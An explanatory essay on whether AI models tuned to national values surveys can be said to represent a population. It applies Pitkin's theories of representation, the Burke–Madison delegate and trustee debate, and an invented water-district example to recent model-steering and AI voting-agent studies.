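# What it would mean for an AI system to represent a population's values

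## What "representing a population" can mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly answer questions on which people and countries disagree, such as how strictly to raise a child, how far to defer to an older relative, or whether a firm should pay everyone the same bonus. Researchers have found that the answers lean towards the values of Western, English-speaking countries. Some people have responded by building or adjusting models for a particular country, and they often say that the resulting model "represents" the country's population or "is aligned with" its values. Political theorists have long disagreed about what it takes for a person or thing to represent others. On some of their accounts, a model that answers as Indians would already represents Indians, but on others it does not.

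Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, made separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international survey of values. Other language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted those answers and one that went against them. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. For each of the five countries, the team trained a copy of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, to prefer the replies that fitted that country's respondents.

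In a blind test, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan read replies from the trained model and the original side by side and picked the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The estimated chance that they would pick the trained model's reply was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The figure for Brazil was too close to 50% to count as a difference. The team had chosen the dilemmas on which the two models diverged most, so the percentages describe cases where a difference was easy to see. Agarwal and colleagues report that evaluators found the replies "more representative of their national values", where "representative" means typical. The test did not cover whether the replies would benefit an Indian user, and nobody in India had authorized the model to speak for them.

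*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. It refers to "faithfully representing a population" and scores its models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy mostly by how closely their answers match survey responses from those countries.

### Values surveys and cultural steering

In a values survey, interviewers ask a sample of each country's adults the same questions about family, work, religion, politics and morals, and people choose from a fixed list of answers. The best-known example, the World Values Survey, began in 1981 and has covered more than 90 countries in seven rounds (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*). The Integrated Values Survey, which supplied the training material for the Indian and Japanese models above, combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and contains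 the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The result for each question is a distribution, the share of people who pick each answer. Social scientists also condense many questions into a few dimensions. The Inglehart-Welzel map places every country on two of them. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (tolerance, having a say).

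Survey organisations call their samples "nationally representative", which can be confusing because "representative" has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace these from "typical" to a proportionate match between sample and population, and then to coverage and inclusion. A proportionate sample lets a statistician estimate how the whole country would answer. But being sampled does not give people the authority to speak for everyone else, and a model does not gain that authority by learning from their answers.

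Cultural steering means making a model answer in line with a named culture or group. The simplest method is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of doing this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey: asking the question in the country's language with nothing added, telling the model that the user came from the country, telling it to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured the distance between the model's answers and the country's survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the distance was about 0.34 with a plain English question, 0.336 when the prompt gave the user's country, 0.313 with the role-play and 0.270 with the prediction. Switching language alone left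 three of the four models slightly further from the country's answers. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three prompts that named a country gave nearly identical results. The prompts also make different requests, since a user who mentions living in Egypt isn't necessarily asking for an Egyptian answer.

Further training changes the model itself. Dey and colleagues trained their models to write out reasons before choosing a reply, in terms of personality, cultural tendencies, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. Working on a much smaller scale, Czolgowski and Iyasele used fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to cut the mismatch between Bielik, a Polish model, and survey respondents by 16.8%. But the error partly moved to other groups. Bielik matched elderly Americans worst before training and elderly Chinese worst afterwards.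 Across the study's three models and three countries, the poorest match was between Qwen, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents, which is a reason not to infer representation from a model's origin.

A more technical method changes the model's internal activity while it computes an answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, fed models the same dilemma with two opposed choices, for example one traditional and one secular. They recorded the numbers each version produced inside the model and averaged the differences over many dilemmas to get a direction, *v*. When the model later answers a question, the researchers replace its internal state *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. The method requires no retraining, though some models were resistant to it. Pushing a model along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel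 map also shifted it along the other, so the researchers could not set a country's two coordinates independently. The same link between the axes appears in human survey answers.

All these methods change what a model says. Whether the change makes the model a representative of anyone depends on what representing is.

### Pitkin's four views

Most modern discussion starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Her basic definition of "represent" is "to make present again", and she describes the different ways people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the four views she identified and the test of success for each.

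Descriptive representation works by resemblance and is judged by its accuracy. A map represents a coastline in this way, and so does a parliament whose members match the public in age, sex and occupation.

In symbolic representation, someone or something stands for a people, in their own eyes or in others', as a monarch or a flag does. The test is how far the people accept the symbol. It cannot be accuracy, because a flag does not resemble the people it represents.

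Substantive representation is about what the representative does. Pitkin defines it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", and the test is whether the results serve those people. She thought this was the best account of political representation.

Formalistic representation depends on how representatives got their position (authorisation) and whether the people they represent can call them to account or remove them (accountability). It sets no standard for how they behave in office, so a lazy member of parliament who won a fair election and can be voted out still represents their constituency in this sense.

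Pitkin sorted these views into two families, which Saward (2006) describes in *The Representative Claim*. Authorisation, accountability and substantive representation are forms of *acting for* someone, while descriptive and symbolic representation are forms of *standing for* them. A person or object can stand for others without doing anything, but acting for them requires an agent whose decisions count as made on their behalf.

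English uses the same verb, "represent", for both. Pitkin (2006) remarks that English speakers connect the way a painting represents with the way an elected legislator does, and that German speakers do not. German has *darstellen* for portraying and *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, argues that "standing for" still blurs the distinction, and he gives a courtroom example. A lawyer represents her client before the court, and in her closing speech she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander. The first relation involves only the lawyer and the client. The second also involves a description of the client, which can be unfair or false even if the lawyer was properly appointed.

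The distinction is useful when applied to the models for India and Japan. The Indian model portrays Indians as people who hold certain values. One evaluator praised this portrayal by calling the model's replies "quintessentially Indian", but that doesn't settle whether the model acts for Indians when one of them asks it for advice. Pitkin thought that people make disputes about representation worse by judging a representative by the test of the wrong view, and that part of the cure is to say which view one has in mind.

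### Opinions, values and interests

The four views leave open which aspects of people a representative should make present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Iris Marion Young separated interests from opinions. Interests are whatever determines people's prospects in life, such as material resources. She included people's values, principles and priorities under opinions.

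In discussing surveys, it also helps to distinguish opinions from values. An opinion is a view on a particular matter, such as whether to keep a tax. A value is a more general standard behind many opinions, such as thrift or a duty to the next generation. People who share a value can hold opposite opinions because they believe different facts, and supporters of the same tax may have unrelated reasons for backing it. Interviewers mostly collect answers to particular questions, and researchers infer values from them.

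That inference involves choices. Agarwal and colleagues sorted survey questions with a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about how the world is (such as whether elections are fair) and about personal habits (such as how often someone attends religious services). This left 41 of the 59 groups of questions. *LKValues* (2026) describes a project to align models with Sri Lankan society. Sri Lanka has no single official statement of national values, and the project used a survey to settle on a list of 40. In both cases, researchers decided what would count as the country's values before any model learned them.

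Interests are harder to define. Pitkin noted that the word can refer to what a person wants, or to what is good for that person regardless of what they want. Theorists of representation have no agreed definition of interests that a researcher could measure, so many political scientists have used the preferences people express instead.

### A district and its water charge

An invented example shows how these ideas differ. A district has 1,000 adults, 600 in the town and 400 on farms. The council asks them whether to keep a charge on water. In the town 80% (480 people) say yes, and on the farms 20% (80 people) do, so 560 of the 1,000 are in favour. Hydrologists agree that the wells will fail within ten years without the charge.

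The yes or no is an opinion. A farmer's no may rest on a value, such as the conviction that people who grow food should not have to pay for water. Having working wells in ten years is an interest, and the 440 people who said no share it, though a farmer who irrigates may also have a competing interest in cheap water this summer.

Suppose the district wants a model that represents it. On the descriptive view, the model should answer as the district does, with a yes about 56 times in 100 when asked the question. On the substantive view, it should help the residents keep their water supply while taking their objections to the charge seriously. On the symbolic view, townspeople and farmers should regard the model as theirs, as they might regard the district's coat of arms. On the formalistic view, the district should have chosen the model by a recognised procedure, or be able to correct or dismiss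 it, regardless of how it answers questions about water.

A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that answers yes 56 times in 100 closely mirrors the district, but its other 44 answers support a course that empties the wells. Always defending the charge protects the water supply, but four in five farmers reject that answer. Either model might have the council's full approval, or no one's approval at all.

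Evidence about real models bears on three disputes that follow from this. One is over what evaluations measure. Researchers may check whether a model gives each answer as often as the population does (distributional alignment), answers faithfully from a perspective when asked to (steerable alignment), or sets out the range of reasonable views (Overton alignment). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such an aim is incomplete unless researchers also state "whose preferences define success", such as those of the whole district or those of the farmers.

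Scholars also disagree about whether a population has fixed values to represent. The figure of 560 might change if the council worded its question differently or after a public meeting with the hydrologists. Saward objects that Pitkin takes the people being represented as given, arguing that representatives help to shape them.

The remaining dispute is whether the right kind of representation depends on what people use the model for. A pollster forecasting a vote on the charge needs the 56%, but a farmer asking the same model whether to plant a thirstier crop needs to be told about the wells. Agarwal and colleagues found a harder case in their results. Their training barely changed the models' answers on equality between men and women, and they suggest that safety training may have prevented a larger change. To match some countries more closely, a model would have had to endorse unequal rights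 to work, and they leave open whether that would be faithful representation or the reproduction of a harmful bias.

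## Answering as the population answers: descriptive representation

On the descriptive view, a model represents a population by answering as its members answer, even when many hold opinions the model's makers dislike. Political thinkers defended this kind of representation long before anyone applied it to software. In 1789 the French politician Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence, a regional assembly, that a representative body should resemble the nation as a scale map resembles its land, with the same proportions. Later campaigners for proportional representation, under which a party's share of seats follows its share of votes, wanted parliament to be a "condensation" of the country. Pitkin collected these images, and the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes them in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*.

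A nation is too large to meet in one room, but if the few who do meet hold the same mix of views as everyone else, their discussions and votes should come out roughly as the nation's would. A district that elects a single member by majority can leave 44% of its voters with no one in the chamber who shares their opinion, whereas a 100-seat assembly with the district's mix of opinions would give them 44 seats. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, lists John Adams and the American Anti-Federalists among those who held this ideal. She also explains that proportion matters when interests conflict, because an assembly in which each side's votes match its numbers in the population comes close to the rule of one person, one vote.

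Another advantage of this ideal is that anyone with the survey data can check whether a language model meets it. A researcher asks the model a survey question many times and compares the share of each answer with the population's. Nobody has to settle which answer is right. In the invented district where 560 of 1,000 adults support a water charge, a developer who thinks the charge wise and one who thinks it unjust would both aim for the model to answer yes 56 times in 100. Matching the population's shares also keeps minority views represented, whereas a model that always gave the most common answer would always answer yes and omit the views of the other 440 adults.

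### Being represented by people like oneself

Modern defenders of descriptive representation mostly want legislatures to include more members of groups that elections leave out, through reserved seats, party lists or redrawn districts, rather than to be a complete miniature of the population. Mansbridge treats shared experience as more central to the idea than visible traits such as skin colour, so a legislator who has farmed is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers. She accepts that legislators should be judged mainly by whether they serve their constituents' interests, but argues that being like their constituents helps them do this in some circumstances, a position she calls a "contingent yes".

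One such circumstance is distrust between a dominant group and a subordinate one. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black Americans were more likely to contact their legislator if the legislator was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect, which fits Mansbridge's view that likeness matters more where distrust is deeper. Mansbridge also describes how Senator Birch Bayh, who supported the Equal Rights Amendment in the early 1970s, offered its campaigners a wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment. They distrusted him, partly because a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical", and they turned it down. Mansbridge believes that a woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the amendment would then very probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but the story shows how distrust can hurt a group even when its representative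 is on its side.

Likeness also helps when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the parties have not yet taken positions on them. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, noticed that an amendment would renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag. No one had raised the matter in her election campaign. She argued against the amendment so forcefully that enough senators changed their votes to defeat it. Mansbridge sees this as an example of "voice", an idea she draws from the political theorist Melissa Williams, because Moseley-Braun's experience also helped her find words that moved the other senators. In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge adds that representatives who resemble their constituents can look within themselves to find those constituents' unspoken interests, and can weigh them in negotiations much as the constituents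 would.

Her two remaining reasons have little to do with policy. The presence of a group's members in office shows that such people are able to rule, and it can strengthen the group's attachment to a political system that once excluded it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises overlapping arguments from Anne Phillips, another leading defender. She argues that members of excluded groups benefit from role models, that justice calls for some compensation for past exclusion, that people with different experiences bring overlooked interests to the agenda, and that a more varied legislature encourages participation.

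A model trained on survey answers responds like the people surveyed but shares none of their experience. That lack of experience weakens the vote-counting argument for descriptive representation less than it weakens the other arguments. Mansbridge says that a right-handed politician can vote for left-handers' interests perfectly well, as long as left-handers can punish her at the next election. A model faces no election, but on questions that a survey has covered, closely matching the answers serves a similar purpose.

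Answering as a population would is harder on new issues. In 1981 a rural legislator in Illinois told Mansbridge that he knew what his constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment because they "were brought up the same way that I am". Their shared upbringing gave him reason to expect that his reaction to an unfamiliar question would match theirs. A model matches people on old questions because its developers trained it on their answers. That match is weaker evidence that the model will answer as they would when no survey has asked the question, and researchers would have to test it on such questions to find out.

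Still, defenders of descriptive representation cannot rest their case entirely on first-hand experience. Wendy Salkin, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, considers the claim that only people who share a group's experience can understand its values. If that were true, a representative could never explain her group's values to outsiders, and sending her to speak to them would achieve little. If people can communicate their experience, a model could in principle pick up some of it from what they say and write, though very little from the boxes they tick on a questionnaire.

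A model that sounds like a population may also win misplaced trust. When Gerald Ford campaigned in Texas, he tried and failed to show Mexican American voters that he was like them by eating a tamale. Mansbridge calls this "pseudo-description". Voters look for such signs because someone who knows their food has often spent time among them. A model that has learned to sound Indian gives the same kind of sign without that experience. Mansbridge warns that even real likeness can lull voters into assuming that their representative is serving their interests.

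The arguments about role models and justice do not apply to AI models. A girl who sees a woman in parliament learns that women can hold office, but a model that answers as women do does not put a woman in office. It could even take a place from a member of the group it represents. Salkin notes that representatives from outside a group may displace those from within it, and a company that consults a simulated panel of farmers has less reason to invite real ones.

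### The spread, the typical member and the perspective

"Answering as the population answers" can also mean several things, and they require different models. The target so far has been the spread of answers, but a model can match that spread perfectly on each question without being a miniature of the people. Suppose the water district's council also asks about a ban on lawn sprinklers, and the same 560 residents who support the charge support the ban. A model that answers yes to each question 56% of the time, independently, matches both results. Yet 49% of its pairs of answers (2 × 0.56 × 0.44) combine a yes with a no, which no resident does. Chasalow and Levy call a sample that matches its population on every variable at once an impossible ideal, partly because it would have to match the combinations too.

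A developer might instead build a system to answer as the typical member of the population would. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical" of their country's values. In the water district, the typical adult lives in town and supports the charge, so a model of that adult would answer yes every time.

Ideas of what is normal or desirable easily shape judgments of what is typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's Black residents out of their results, yet many readers took the book as a portrait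 of America.

Language models also lean towards the typical for a technical reason. Daniel Mwesigwa argues that because they favour likely continuations of a text, they favour the most common expressions of a culture. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, add that the usual training methods strengthen this effect, since developers combine many people's judgments into a single numerical reward. Political theorists call a related danger essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature. Mansbridge considers it the greatest drawback of reserving places for particular groups. Her remedy is to have several representatives who disagree. She thinks Black Americans were better represented in a Congress that included both William Gray and George Crockett than they would have been with only one of them. Gray did not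 support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa.

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young proposed something else to represent, which she called a social perspective. People's positions in society attune them to some meanings and relationships that others overlook. Two farmers can share a perspective because both know which wells run dry first and how a bill in the irrigation season affects a small farm, but they can still vote differently on the charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's perspectives show in the kinds of questions they ask during a discussion. A model that represented the farmers' perspective would raise the wells and the timing of bills with a user from the town, and could do so without recommending a yes or no vote.

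Proportion matters much less here. *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, another chapter of Young's book, presents the exchange of such experience as a way to correct the bias that arises when one group's partial view defines the problem. In theory, one speaker from a group can supply the missing knowledge, however small the group is. Mansbridge replies that in practice a group usually needs more than one, because its members disagree among themselves, develop ideas together and find it easier to speak up in numbers. She also says that a good discussion should not simply reproduce every view in the population. A model that copies the population's spread of answers would include the useless or harmful views that, she says, the choice of representatives should filter out to some degree.

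Young rejects the idea that a representative should be identical to the represented. She argues that the people have no single will to copy, and that speaking *for* constituents differs from speaking *as* they would. She judges representation by how well representatives and constituents stay connected over time through authorization and accountability. A values survey does little to show whether a model conveys a perspective, because respondents choose from a fixed list and can't ask their own questions. Developers would need interviews, or panels of people in the relevant position who read the model's replies and say what it has missed.

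### Information without authority

Pitkin's main objection to the descriptive view is that resembling people is not a way of acting for them. In a passage Farrell quotes, Pitkin says that representing, on this view, "means giving information about the represented", and that a good representative gives accurate information. A map can give accurate information even if nobody authorised it and nobody can remove it. Pitkin adds that the view leaves no room for "leadership, initiative, or creative action", because the representative is meant to reflect opinions people already hold.

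Mansbridge thinks this last charge goes too far. She had studied New England town meetings, where residents make decisions directly, and she can easily imagine a random sample of Americans showing as much initiative as a town meeting does. She would not put such a sample in charge of national lawmaking, which takes more skill. But her reply depends on the sample consisting of people, who can think again and propose things in a way that a table of survey answers cannot. If a model departed from the table in order to lead, it would no longer match the population's answers, and that match is what made it descriptive.

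The lack of authority and accountability is harder to answer. Farrell uses it to explain why people in AI who care about democracy so often favour sortition, which means choosing a small representative group of citizens by lot. His example is a call for proposals in which OpenAI invited teams to design a process for a "broadly representative group" to discuss questions such as whether a model should reflect the median person in the world or in the user's country. The results would not be binding, at least at first. Farrell points out that the public has delegated nothing to such a group and cannot hold it to account, and the group will probably have disbanded before outsiders learn what it decided.

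Farrell suggests that engineers find the approach natural because they routinely work with "lossy" representations, compressed versions that drop detail and keep what is useful. A group of citizens that preserves the main proportions of a country looks like another such representation, which an engineer can start improving at once. He also suggests that companies have a less innocent reason to like the approach, since it lets them hand over awkward questions while keeping control of releases and profits. He calls his theories "highly speculative" and stresses that many of the people involved are sincere. Part of his explanation fits the work on national models well, because a team with survey data has a target, a training method and a score, and can make progress without settling who may speak for the country.

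The information still has value, but a model that copies the spread of answers conveys it badly. In a parliament, representatives of the 56% and the 44% sit in the same chamber and hear one another. A farmer who asks the district's model about the water charge gets one answer, and can't tell from a yes whether 56% or 96% of the district agrees. The farmer would have to ask hundreds of times to recover the proportions. A model that replied that about 56% of adults support the charge, most of them in the town, would be far more informative, but it would be describing the population rather than answering as the population answers.

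### Choosing which features to copy

No representative body can mirror a population in every respect, so someone has to decide which characteristics it should match. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor criticised a US law that required the citizens on health boards to be "broadly representative" of the social, economic, linguistic and racial groups in their area. They wrote that representing left-handers or redheads defies common sense, but that the idea of a mirror gives little guidance on which characteristics do deserve representation. Chasalow and Levy find the same difficulty in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a group tries to found a congress for all humanity and the only perfect one turns out to be the world itself. One delegate might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

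Mansbridge argues that left-handers should have a voice in discussions of surgical instrument design, because they know something relevant, and should have votes in proportion to their numbers whenever their interests conflict with other people's. For special measures such as reserved seats, she also asks whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them from doing so. These tests work best when a legislature is considering a particular decision or history. A general-purpose model answers questions about almost anything, so its developers cannot know in advance which differences between people will matter.

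Another solution is to let the people being represented choose the features. *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues, 2022) describes a primary election in the Swiss canton of Valais, where a citizens' movement needed 96 candidates for a constitutional assembly. The movement first held a vote on three criteria: equal numbers of men and women, minimum shares for three age groups, and reserved places for municipalities. Of the 347 people who took part, between 70% and 77% approved each criterion. Three months later, 1,308 people voted for candidates. A program then chose the list whose candidates had the most votes in total, among all lists of the required size that met the criteria.

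The final list had 48 men and 48 women and included people from 40 of the 63 municipalities. But in the district of Monthey, which had 17 places, a candidate with 64 votes lost while one with 27 won, because the criteria required four people over 65 and only four were standing. The winning list there received 1,440 votes in total, while the 17 most popular candidates received 1,507. Across the canton, 31 of the 96 places were certain to go to particular candidates before voting began. The movement's board, which included two of the study's authors, had drawn up the three criteria, so the voters chose among options that others had written.

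Developers of national models have mostly made such choices themselves, as when Agarwal and colleagues dropped 18 of the 59 groups of survey questions. Matching a model to a survey still leaves its maker much discretion, because someone has to pick the survey, the questions and the reference population, and decide whether the model should match subgroups or only the total. In the water district, the true share of yes answers is 80% in the town and 20% on the farms, so a model that answers yes 56% of the time to everybody matches the total but misrepresents both groups. A vote like the one in Valais could give residents a say in these decisions before training begins.

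### Accurate portraits and equal standing

Engelmann and Susser doubt that accuracy is the right goal. They argue that most social groups have no stable boundary against which to check a portrait. Migration and diasporas blur the lines between groups, and members disagree about what their culture is. It is also unclear who has the authority to say that a portrait misrepresents the group. Inviting members to take part helps, but the developer usually still decides whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their views change the model.

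A description of a population could do harm even if everyone accepted it as accurate. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they arguably also reinforced an association that keeps women's status and pay lower. On this account, a demeaning portrayal wrongs people by lowering their standing in society ("misrecognition"), which it can do even if it is accurate.

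They replace accuracy with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of parity of participation. Fraser holds that justice requires social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. People need enough material resources and institutions that do not treat some kinds of people as worth less. A Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop has enough money but is still not treated as a peer. Fraser applies the test between groups, rejecting marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples. She also applies it within groups, so a religious minority cannot claim recognition for a practice that subordinates its own women.

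Parity of participation offers an answer to the hard case that Agarwal and colleagues met, where matching some countries more closely would have required a model to endorse unequal rights to work. The principle counts against endorsing that view, however accurately the endorsement would reflect the population. The model could still report how many respondents hold it.

The standard is much harder to apply than a comparison with a survey. Fraser writes that it "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and Engelmann and Susser conclude that people must work out what it requires through public argument. They admit that there are reasonable objections to depicting a higher share of women among doctors than there really is, and that doing so might make a system less reliable and reduce its users' trust. A developer therefore has no rule for cases on which the public disagrees.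 Someone must also decide when a model may depart from the facts for the sake of equality, which raises the problem of authority again.

Defenders of accuracy can also answer part of the criticism. Researchers can survey a defined population, such as adults living in India in a given year, without deciding where Indian culture begins and ends, and the results apply only to that population. Disagreement within a group is a serious problem for a description of its typical member, but the spread of answers records that disagreement, at least on the questions and options the researchers wrote.

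Accuracy is also a useful check on stereotypes. Engelmann and Susser agree, and still treat inaccuracy as a warning sign of misrecognition. Research they review found that models often produce caricatures when told to play a member of a social group. Suppose a model, told to answer as a farmer from the water district, rejects the charge every time. In the survey, 80 of the 400 farmers support it, so comparing the two would show that the model gives every farmer the majority's view. That kind of comparison would have found little wrong with the image searches for doctors and nurses, because their results were close to the truth.

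## Acting for the population's interests: substantive representation

A lawyer can serve a client well without resembling her, and on the substantive view the same is true of anyone who represents a population. How well the water district's model represents the residents therefore depends on what it does for them, including the 440 adults who oppose the charge.

Pitkin's version of this view also requires representatives to be responsive, as she explains in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Representatives need some independence, because someone who only carries messages isn't acting on anyone's behalf. But the people they represent can also act and judge for themselves, so they must in some sense be acting through their representatives. A parent who chooses an infant's food also acts in the infant's interest, but the infant has no considered opinion for the parent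 to respond to. Pitkin concludes that representatives need not always do what people ask, but people's wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and representatives should not be in serious, persistent conflict with the people they represent. A representative who keeps acting against people's wishes therefore owes them a justification based on their own interests.

In a French version of her closing chapter, Pitkin rules out both the "independent expert" and the "mere commissioner". In the water district, an independent expert would only tell the farmers to pay the charge because the hydrologists are right, while a mere commissioner would write the farmers' letter against it without mentioning the wells.

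### Instructions and judgment

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what the people they represent say they want, from trustees, who use their own judgment about what is good for those people. The classic defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city elected him and Henry Cruger to parliament. Cruger had told the voters that their instructions should bind him, and Burke disagreed. He accepted that voters' wishes "ought to have great weight" and that a member should put their interest before his own. But he argued that a member also owes voters his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving" them if he gives it up to please them.

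Burke said the voters' will should win if government were a matter of will, but he thought it a matter of reason. His main argument was that voters who issue instructions in advance lack information, because they decide before the discussion starts, perhaps three hundred miles from where it takes place. Answers to a values survey have the same weakness when a developer uses them as instructions to a model. People give them at one moment, often without hearing the other side, and the model keeps repeating them for as long as it is in use.

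He also argued that parliament serves one nation with one interest, so a member should not act on a local interest that harms everyone else. This is a separate point about whose interests count, since a member could accept it and still defer to the voters' judgment on every question.

Burke acted on his own doctrine. According to the editor's introduction to his speech, he went against his constituents' wishes, notably over trade with Ireland, and by 1780 he had so little chance of re-election that he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat elsewhere, so Bristol's voters could remove him as their trustee but could not keep him out of parliament.

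*The Concept of Representation* explains that Burke also believed most people were incapable of governing themselves and needed a "natural aristocracy" to guide them. He held that Birmingham, which elected no members of parliament, had "virtual" representation through Bristol because both cities lived by trade. On this theory, someone in power can represent people who did not choose or instruct him, as long as he shares their interest. A company that tries to serve a country's interests with a model, without asking anyone who lives there, relies on much the same idea.

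Theorists often name James Madison as the leading defender of delegates. In *Federalist 10*, an essay defending the proposed US constitution, he described a republic as "the delegation of the government" to a few elected citizens. He also warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". This is still a good argument for keeping close control of representatives, because voters cannot count on them to have good judgment. Madison hoped that a large and varied population would limit the damage bad leaders could do, because representatives who answered to many different interests would find it harder to serve one faction.

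But the same essay also says that elected representatives will "refine and enlarge the public views", since their wisdom may best discern the country's true interest, which sounds much more like Burke. *Federalist 63* (1788), by either Madison or Hamilton, recommends a senate to protect the people from "their own temporary errors and delusions", but also holds that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail. A senator who resists a passing mood is therefore siding with what the people will think once they have calmed down. This is easier to defend than siding with the senator's own opinion, but harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what people will think.

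### Rehfeld's three distinctions

If Madison can supply arguments for both sides, the contrast between delegates and trustees may be too crude. In *Representation Rethought*, Andrew Rehfeld (2009) argues that it conflates three distinctions. The first is whether representatives aim at the good of everyone or of one part. The second is whether they rely on their own judgment or someone else's. The third is their responsiveness, meaning how much the prospect of a sanction, usually losing the next election, affects what they do. With two options for each, there are eight types of representative.

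Suppose the water district's 400 farmers send someone to speak for them at the council. The textbook delegate seeks the farmers' good, accepts their view of what that is, and expects to be replaced for disobeying them. The textbook trustee seeks the good of the whole district, relies on personal judgment about the hydrology, and does not worry about the next election.

In mixed cases, a representative might care only about the farmers and still support the charge, because farm wells will fail along with the rest. That representative could bargain for a lower rate for small farms, which a trustee for the whole district might have no reason to seek. Another might want what is best for the district but defer to the farmers about what that is, trusting their knowledge of the land. A third might privately agree with the hydrologists but vote no out of fear.

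Developers can set a model's aim and its source of judgment separately. They can instruct it to advise for an individual farmer's benefit or for the district's, and to follow the farmer's opinion or assess the evidence itself. Models are largely unresponsive to sanctions. A farmer can stop using a model but can't vote it out, and neither prospect affects its answers the way an election weighed on Burke.

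### An experiment with invented voters

Researchers usually test agents for individual citizens as delegates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), for example, scores personal "digital twins" on how well they predict stated preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the delegate role with a trustee's.

They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One of them, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who volunteers at his church in San Diego. Four models then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person. The team classed ten policies as contested, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. They judged that experts largely agree on the other five, which covered carbon emissions, genetically modified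 food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. Each policy also had a version with the wording reversed.

As a delegate, a model answered prompts such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?" As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a yes or no vote.

The team used two formulas. In the first, the model gives a score for each of six five-year periods, *u*₀ to *u*₅, and the total is

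*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The trustee votes yes if the total for passing the policy is higher than the total for rejecting it. When α is 1, all 30 years count equally, and as α falls the later years count for less and less.

For example, with the charge, a farmer in the water district might score 40 in each of the first two periods and 60 in each of the remaining four. Without it, the farmer might score 70 in each of the first two periods and then, with the wells dry, 10 in each of the other four. At α = 1, the totals are 320 with the charge and 180 without, so the trustee votes yes. At α = 0.5, the totals are about 88 with the charge and 110 without, so the trustee votes no. The vote changes from no to yes as α rises past roughly 0.65.

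The second formula uses only two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term:

*U* = α*u*(short) + (1 − α)*u*(long)

Here α is reversed, so a high value gives more weight to the short term. Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. A Claude model scored the outcome for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if universal healthcare passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. The weighted totals are equal at α = 0.5, so the trustee votes for universal healthcare whenever the long term gets more than half the weight. As her delegate, the same model voted against it.

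In both examples, the evidence stays the same and the choice of α decides the vote. People disagree about how much of today's comfort to give up for the 2050s, and neither formula includes the voter's own view on this.

Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default stance, the position it takes when it has no person to represent. The table gives the share of the models' votes on contested policies that matched this default, first when the models acted as delegates and then when they acted as trustees that gave most weight to the long term. The rows for voters average over all four models.

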